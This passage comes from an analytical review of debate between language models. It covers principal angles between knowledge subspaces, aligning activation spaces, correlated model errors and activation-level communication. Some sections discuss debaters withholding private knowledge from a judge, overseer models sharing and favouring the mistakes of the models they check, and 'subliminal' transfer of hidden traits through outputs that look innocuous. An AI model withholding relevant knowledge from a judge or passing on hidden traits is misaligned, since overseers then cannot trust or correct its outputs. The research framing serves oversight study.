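A competitive model might reveal directions that are less useful. Young measures its honesty with a rate γ, which is the value of (w·d)² for the direction it reveals divided by the highest value available. If γ stays above zero, A still catches up, and Young estimates that the number of rounds this takes is proportional to m/γ. If γ is zero, B reveals only irrelevant directions and A learns nothing that raises its score. Young suggests that γ is near 1 when the bonus in the game is below its threshold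 and near 0 above it, but doesn't derive this from the game.

B cannot withhold its secret indefinitely if it must send something new each round. Only m − 1 independent private directions can be irrelevant to w, so in the example B would run out after three rounds. After that, it could withhold the secret only by repeating earlier information or sending nothing.

Research on prediction markets explains more fully when rivals withhold information. In these markets, traders take turns updating a shared forecast and earn money for improving it. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, distinguish substitutes from complements. Pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less once the other is known, like a barometer reading and a view of the clouds when predicting rain, and complements if each is worth more, like the temperature and the dew point, which predict rain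 well only together. Under strict versions of these conditions, traders with substitutes reveal what they know immediately, and traders with complements wait as long as possible. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) gives a small example in which Alice trades in the first and third stages and Bob in the second. In one equilibrium with complements, Bob reveals his information in the second stage and Alice waits until the third to reveal hers.

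Both cases occur in Young's model. In the three-dimensional example, each subspace is worth 0.707 alone but adds only 0.293 to the other, so they are substitutes. The two lines 5° apart are complements when w is perpendicular to one of them, because they are worth 0 and 0.087 separately and 1 together. If the market results carried over to debate, models with complementary knowledge would gain the most from combining it but would also have a reason to withhold it. This is only an analogy, since the theorems concern traders who reason perfectly about probabilities and are paid for each improvement.

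Young predicts that short debates are enough for models fine-tuned from the same base, since they probably differ in few directions, and that longer debates are worthwhile for models with different pretraining. In experiments on code and logic, *When does debate help a weak judge?* found that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message and that removing the rebuttals changed little. This fits the first half of the prediction, but it could equally mean that the rebuttals were poor. Testing the prediction would require varying and measuring how much private knowledge each pair of models has.

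### The assumptions and Young's defence of them

The formula for the gain depends on four assumptions:

- The score is a linear function of the output's vector.
- One map places both models' outputs in the same space.
- The judge scores every output exactly as the constitution would.
- Debate reaches the joint score.

Young concedes that real constitutions aren't linear. A rule such as "be helpful, harmless and honest" combines several conditions, some with thresholds. Young argues that linear models have nonetheless worked well in research on representations, and that any smooth score is approximately linear near a particular output. Young also believes that the main insight, that the gain depends on the angles and preferences together, would hold without linearity.

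The size of the gain depends on how answers are scored. In another of Young's examples, A can represent only e₁ and e₂, B can represent only e₃ and e₄, and the score is the smaller of h·e₁ and h·e₃. Each model scores zero alone because it lacks one of the two required components. Together they can produce (e₁ + e₃)/√2, which scores 0.707. Under linear scoring, combining orthogonal models improves on the better one by at most 41%, but this limit doesn't apply when an answer needs both components.

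The model also assumes a perfect judge, which is a strong assumption. Young accepts that human judges make mistakes and can be manipulated, and that a noisy judge might not recognise a good combined answer even if the debaters found one. The model also leaves out what the judge already knows, which seems to matter in practice. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) describes earlier work in which debate beat direct question answering when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, but had mixed results on other tasks. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that debate helps most when it supplies missing information, and less when the judge has to give up an existing belief.

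The fourth assumption is really a definition, because Young sets the value of debate equal to the joint score instead of deriving it from the debaters' moves. The two-action game then shows how debaters could fall short of that score. Young therefore describes the gain as an upper limit on what debate can achieve. Real debaters might exceed this limit, though, if reading each other's arguments led them to ideas outside both original subspaces.

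### How far real models fall short

Models can miss the joint optimum even when they have no reason to compete. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave groups of models 65 decisions to make. The models in each group received some shared facts, which favoured a wrong option, and each also received facts that the others didn't have. In one task, the models had to choose where to send people evacuated from a town. All of them were told that one destination lay across a bridge and had hotels ready. Only one was told that the river was nearly as high as the bridge, and only one other was told that a dam upstream was about to release water.

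Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. On a subset of 18 tasks, forcing every agent to disclose its facts at the start raised accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could combine the facts once they had them, but they failed to share them in an ordinary discussion. Li and colleagues hadn't told the agents that they had different information. In a smaller test with GPT-4.1, telling them to share everything raised accuracy only to 46.7%.

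These facts were in the prompts, where a model can copy them out. Sharing knowledge learned in training may be harder, because a model first has to recall what is relevant. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may cooperate better. GPT-4.1's accuracy also rose from 3.7% to 80.0% under a simple protocol in which each agent had to share one or two facts and give a reason to doubt the leading option before voting.

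Incentives matter too, as Young's game suggests. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models look for errors in GPT-4's answers. In the competitive version, each debater tried to persuade the judge of an assigned position. In the collaborative version, the debaters had to add missing evidence and accept each other's correct points. The researchers used the F2 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises missed errors more than false alarms. Collaborative debate scored 12 to 37 points higher than competitive debate in four pairings, each tested over ten runs.

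Its advantage over a single model was much smaller. When GPT-4o mini worked with Llama-3.1-70B, which is about as good at this task, the pair beat the better of the two by 2.1 or 2.6 points, depending on which model also served as judge. When GPT-4o mini worked with the weaker Mistral Small, it scored 79.4, slightly below the 81.0 it scored alone. Yet the two models in each pair differed considerably in what they got right. A judge that always chose the correct model's answer would have removed between 18% and 77% of the better model's errors, depending on the pair and the task.

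Chen and colleagues also prove that competitive debate has an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information about the right answer, so a perfectly rational judge would do no better than without a debate. The theorem is about the worst equilibrium for competitive debate but the best one for collaborative debate, so it can't establish that collaboration always does better. But it shows that competition alone doesn't guarantee the joint score that Young assumes.

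Competition can also help. In experiments by Li and colleagues, telling one agent in a group of four to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, perhaps because it kept the others from agreeing too soon. The same instruction lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%. A single threshold for harmful competition, like the one in Young's game, doesn't describe both results.

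None of these experiments measured principal angles, so they test whether debate can reach the joint optimum but not whether the angles predict the gain. Measuring the angles requires a space that both models share. Young considers a shared space most natural to assume for models fine-tuned from the same base, because their activations start out in the same coordinates. For models trained separately, a researcher must first align their spaces, and the angles then depend partly on the alignment method.

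## Measured differences in knowledge between models

Principal angles require shared coordinates, which separately trained models don't have. Entry 7 of one model's activation vector has no particular relation to entry 7 of the other's, and the two vectors may not even have the same length. A researcher can try to align the two spaces first, or can compare the models' answers, which requires no shared space.

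### Aligning two activation spaces

If we apply the same random rotation to every activation in a model and adjust its weights to compensate, the model still gives the same answers. But in thousands of dimensions, its new virology subspace is probably almost at right angles to the old one. Comparing the two in raw coordinates would wrongly suggest that the model's knowledge had changed.

Procrustes alignment looks for the rotation that best undoes such a difference. Run both models on the same texts and put their centred activations into the rows of X and Y. The aim is to find the orthogonal matrix R that minimises

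‖XR − Y‖²

Since R preserves lengths, this is the same as maximising tr(RᵀXᵀY). If XᵀY = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition, the trace can't exceed the sum of the singular values, and it reaches that sum when

R = UVᵀ

For models of different widths, one can first reduce both sets of activations to the same number of principal components.

In linear stitching, a researcher fits an unrestricted linear map that turns model A's activation at one layer into a replacement for model B's, then runs B's remaining layers on the replacement. If B still answers well, its later layers can use what A computed. This tests function directly, but the map can change angles freely, so the angles that remain after stitching mean little.

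Linear CKA, the similarity score that Park and colleagues used for knowledge and prediction subspaces, doesn't require an alignment step. Rotating either model's activations doesn't change the score, and the two models can have different widths. However, it gives only one number for the whole comparison and no angles.

### How alignment hides or creates an angle

Fitting the alignment on the subject under study can hide a difference between the models. Suppose the virology texts span ten dimensions in each model. XᵀY then generally has ten nonzero singular values. The corresponding columns of U span A's virology subspace, and those of V span B's. The rotation UVᵀ maps one subspace exactly onto the other, so every principal angle is 0°. The angles would also be 0° if B's texts were shuffled so that each activation was paired with the wrong one.

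Fitting the alignment on too little text can make identical models appear to differ. When two such models with 4,096 entries per activation are aligned using one activation from each of 500 general texts, the centred activations span at most 499 dimensions, and the fit leaves the rotation of the other 3,597 arbitrary. If only a tenth of a virology direction's squared length lies within those 499 dimensions, the aligned copies of that direction have a cosine of about 0.1, or an angle of about 84°.

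It therefore helps to align a model with a rotated copy of itself, using the same number of texts, and check that the angles are near 0°. Shuffling the text pairs should make the angles much larger. The alignment texts should be broad and separate from those used to estimate the subspaces.

### Fine-tuned versions of one model

Researchers can skip the alignment step for models fine-tuned from the same base, just as experts trained alongside one frozen base can work together in a single model.

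Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026), in *One Model to Translate Them All?*, compared eight fine-tuned checkpoints of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They trained all the weights of each checkpoint on 5 to 10 million sentence pairs for a single translation direction, either from English into Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu, or from one of these languages into English.

The checkpoints used largely the same neurons. The researchers recorded how often each MLP neuron was active and compared these rates between checkpoints. The cosine similarity between the two lists of rates was typically above 0.98 in the middle and upper layers. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it would be if rates could be negative, because two unrelated lists of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 already have a cosine of about 0.75.

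The principal angles, by contrast, grew substantially in the upper layers among the checkpoints that translate from English. To measure them, Gain and colleagues averaged each checkpoint's activations over the tokens of each translation, kept the leading principal components, and took the median principal angle at every layer.

Rotation of the space during fine-tuning could produce large angles by itself, but CKA also fell, and rotation can't lower CKA. At the last layer, each checkpoint's average CKA with the checkpoints for other languages was 0.10–0.25 on the translations, compared with at least 0.95 on the English source text. The difference in language might explain some of the low CKA on translations, but CKA with the base model on the same language was also only 0.15–0.29. When all the checkpoints translated into English, CKA between them on the translations stayed at 0.78–0.89.

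The researchers then merged the four checkpoints for each direction, using four methods that combine their weight changes. The table gives average BLEU scores, which measure overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.8 | 2.3 |
| Four separate checkpoints, each on its own language | 32.6 | 18.2 |
| One model trained on all four languages | 17.9 | 11.2 |
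| Best merge | 22.1 | 3.6 |

The best merge kept about half of the improvement over the base model when the target was English, but only 8% when the targets differed. The base model's weakness in the Indian languages explains some of the failure. When the targets were German, French, Arabic and Ukrainian, which the base model handles better, the best merge kept about 27%.

Gain and colleagues tested whether the upper layers were responsible for the damage by replacing the last five layers of the merged model with those of the checkpoint for the target language. This raised the average score from 3.6 to 7.2, while replacing five randomly chosen earlier layers raised it only to 4.2. The upper layers therefore account for part of the damage, but the model still scored far below 18.2 with those layers replaced.

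Large angles and failed merges occurred together here, but the checkpoints with large angles also had different target languages, so the angles may not be the cause. Models that fail to merge may still be usable together. The researchers trained a separate low-rank adapter for each Indian language and loaded whichever one they needed, which gave an average score of 18.0, compared with close to zero when they merged the adapters.

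### Shared mistakes

Comparing models by their answers avoids the problem of coordinates, but it needs a correction for accuracy. Two models that each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right will agree on 82% of them even if their mistakes are unrelated. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed a chance-adjusted measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap. It found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable, and that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

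Both results are a problem for oversight. A supervisor that makes the same mistakes as the model it checks will miss those mistakes, and may also prefer that model's answers. Young attributes the trend to principal angles between models shrinking as their training data converge. Goel and colleagues measure only the models' answers, so their results can't confirm this explanation.

Other studies have found that models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.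 Such overlap limits the benefit of consulting a second model. The best three-judge panel in *SLMJury* (2026) was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

### Problems that only one model solves

Models with similar accuracy can solve different problems. In *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026) gave 500 problems from the MATH benchmark to two pairs of small models. One pair was two Qwen models, and the other was a Qwen model and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. Each model solved 65–67% of all the problems and 21–26% of the problems that the other model in its pair missed.

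The two models in each pair shared most of their mistakes. Had their mistakes been independent, each model would have solved about 65% of the problems the other missed. Counting every problem that at least one model solved, a pair solved 74%, about eight points more than a single model. The differences were concentrated in the hardest third of the problems, where both models solved only about half of the problems that either solved.

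### Why different errors need not mean different knowledge

Two runs of the same model can also make different mistakes. Suppose a model always solves 50% of the problems, never solves 20%, and solves each of the remaining 30% half of the time. Its average accuracy is 65%, so the first run misses 35 of every 100 problems. On average, a second run solves 7.5 of those 35, or 21%. This equals the lower end of Liu and colleagues' range, even though the model's knowledge is the same in both runs. With deterministic decoding, a second run would repeat the first, but a small change to the prompt could change which of the uncertain problems the model solves.

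Liu and colleagues removed some of this luck by letting the models attempt each problem several times. In batches of 256 MATH problems, the learner failed every attempt on 62 to 70, depending on the model, and its peer solved 6 to 9 of these (10–13%). The comparison with the first test is rough because the batches and settings differed, but it suggests that much of the 21–26% would disappear if the learner could try again.

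*Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (2026) gave copies of one model, Gemma-3-12B, different instructions and sampling temperatures so that they would answer differently despite having the same stored knowledge. After a debate on 262 hard MATH problems, their majority answer was correct at most 63.7% of the time, compared with 67.9% for copies with uniform settings. As the copies converged on the same answers, the share of problems that at least one of them got right fell by 4.45 points, so the copies abandoned some correct answers during the debate instead of spreading them.

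Counting the questions that at least one model gets right can exaggerate what a group knows. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and at least one was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper concludes that the collective "knows" the answers, but if each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing independently would be right 98.7% of the time. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

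Shared errors are also ambiguous, since the question itself may lead many models to the same wrong option. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by using the other models' answers to estimate how often a pair would agree on a wrong option anyway. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 between models' errors in rough numerical estimates, after limiting the influence of extreme values, but cautions that these correlations don't identify the cause.

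Better evidence of different knowledge would be a question that one model answers correctly in nearly every wording and on nearly every attempt, while the other almost never answers it correctly.

### Passing information between models

Models normally exchange information as text, but researchers have also connected their activations. Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu (2026), in *The Bicameral Model*, ran two frozen models side by side, one token at a time. A small trained network f translates the sender's activation, and a learned gate σ between 0 and 1 mixes it into the receiver's:

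h_new = (1 − σ) h_receiver + σ f(h_sender)

In the arithmetic experiment, both models were copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, but only one could use a calculator. That model had to get the question from the other's activations and send the result back through activations too. Accuracy rose from 36.2% to 96.5% in the best of 890 arrangements, and 95% of the arrangements beat the single model. When the researchers kept the trained connection but bypassed the second model, accuracy was 48.0%, so most of the gain came from the partner with the calculator.

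But the connection lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 49.6% to 39.1%. Sharing coordinates wasn't enough for communication between the copies. When the researchers passed activations between them without translation and trained only the gates, arithmetic accuracy was 39.0%. Adding small trained adapters to the models raised it to as much as 84.2%.

*Share the Symbol, Not the Vector* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) passes information between models without aligning their spaces. The sender reads a private description, such as "A is red and sweet", picks matching words from a shared list of 221, and sends their positions in the list. The receiver has its own direction for each word, calculated as the average change in its activation when that word replaces "unknown" in twelve generic contexts. It adds the directions for "red" and "sweet" to its activations at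 the places reserved for object A.

Li and colleagues then exchanged one property between two objects and asked about both properties before and after. The receiver passed only if all four answers were correct. Across 25 pairs of different models, it passed 72.0–98.3% of the time. When the researchers assigned each word the direction of another word, the pass rate fell to at most 4.4%, so the receivers were using the content of the message. Sending the same words as ordinary text usually worked as well or better. On a harder task that also required knowing which country a landmark is in, receivers passed 23.9–64.0% of the time.

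These experiments transferred either a calculator's result or facts from a prompt. They show that two models don't need matching geometry to exchange information, but they don't test whether a model can find and send everything relevant that it learned in training.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem and then acted as a critic that agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct, and such judgements could serve as rewards in training. Compared with letting the proposer argue alone, adding the critic raised the judge's F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings. It had no clear effect in the other two.

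Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic lacked this advantage and the judge checked less after a critic had responded. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

The proposer and critic were the same model, so by Young's formula a debate between them should produce nothing better than the best output either could produce alone. The debate can still help a weaker judge, and Elasky and colleagues measure how much it does.

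### What a competitor's outputs reveal

When a model competes with another, there may be a reason to keep its knowledge private. But if the model uses that knowledge in answers its rival can see, the rival's developer can collect the answers and train on them, which is called distillation. Only knowledge left out of those answers is protected, and that knowledge doesn't help the model win.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each of two Qwen models on all the correct MATH solutions that the other had produced during training. These models scored 8.1 and 6.9 points lower than models trained only by reinforcement learning on their own attempts, but higher than the original pretrained models.

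A more selective method worked better. During reinforcement learning, the learner copied a peer's solution only if all of its own attempts had failed and an automatic checker had accepted the peer's. This method scored 1.0 and 3.8 points higher than reinforcement learning alone, in one training run per method. In a sample batch, the learner copied solutions to only about 3% of the problems, so a small number of visible answers may be enough to help a rival. However, the peers in this experiment weren't trying to hide anything.

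A model's outputs may also carry traits that a reader wouldn't notice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on the sequences sometimes showed a preference for cats, although the data never mentioned them. Cloud and colleagues called this effect subliminal learning and found it in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Schrodi and colleagues found it in Gemma-3-4B.

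A developer therefore can't rule out leakage by reading what its model writes. But a fondness for cats is a disposition, and passing it on is very different from passing on a body of facts about virology. Cloud and colleagues also didn't find the effect when teacher and student had different base models, as would be the case for most competitors' models. The title of the 2026 paper attributes the effect to low-rank adapters, which would narrow the risk further. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether low-rank adapters could explain the GPT results.

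### Do angles predict gains from cooperation?

Young's predicted gain from private knowledge depends on the principal angles between two models. A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that measured these angles and tested whether they predict how much the models gain by cooperating, though it may have missed one. Gain and colleagues did a similar study, but they combined weights instead of having the models cooperate.

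In the calculator experiment, cooperation between two copies of one model raised accuracy by 60 points because one copy had a tool. The copies have identical weights, so the principal angles between their stored knowledge are 0°, and the angles alone could not have predicted this gain. A fair test of whether angles predict gains from cooperation would have to give both models the same tools and the same information in their prompts.

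A study could start with many models fine-tuned from one base on data that overlaps to different degrees. For each pair, researchers would measure the principal angles between their subspaces at a layer where editing those subspaces changes the answers, and count the questions that only one model answers reliably. They would then let the two models exchange messages and compare the improvement with what two runs of the better model achieve together. The angles would be useful for choosing partners if, among pairs of similar accuracy, they predicted the extra improvement better than the count did.
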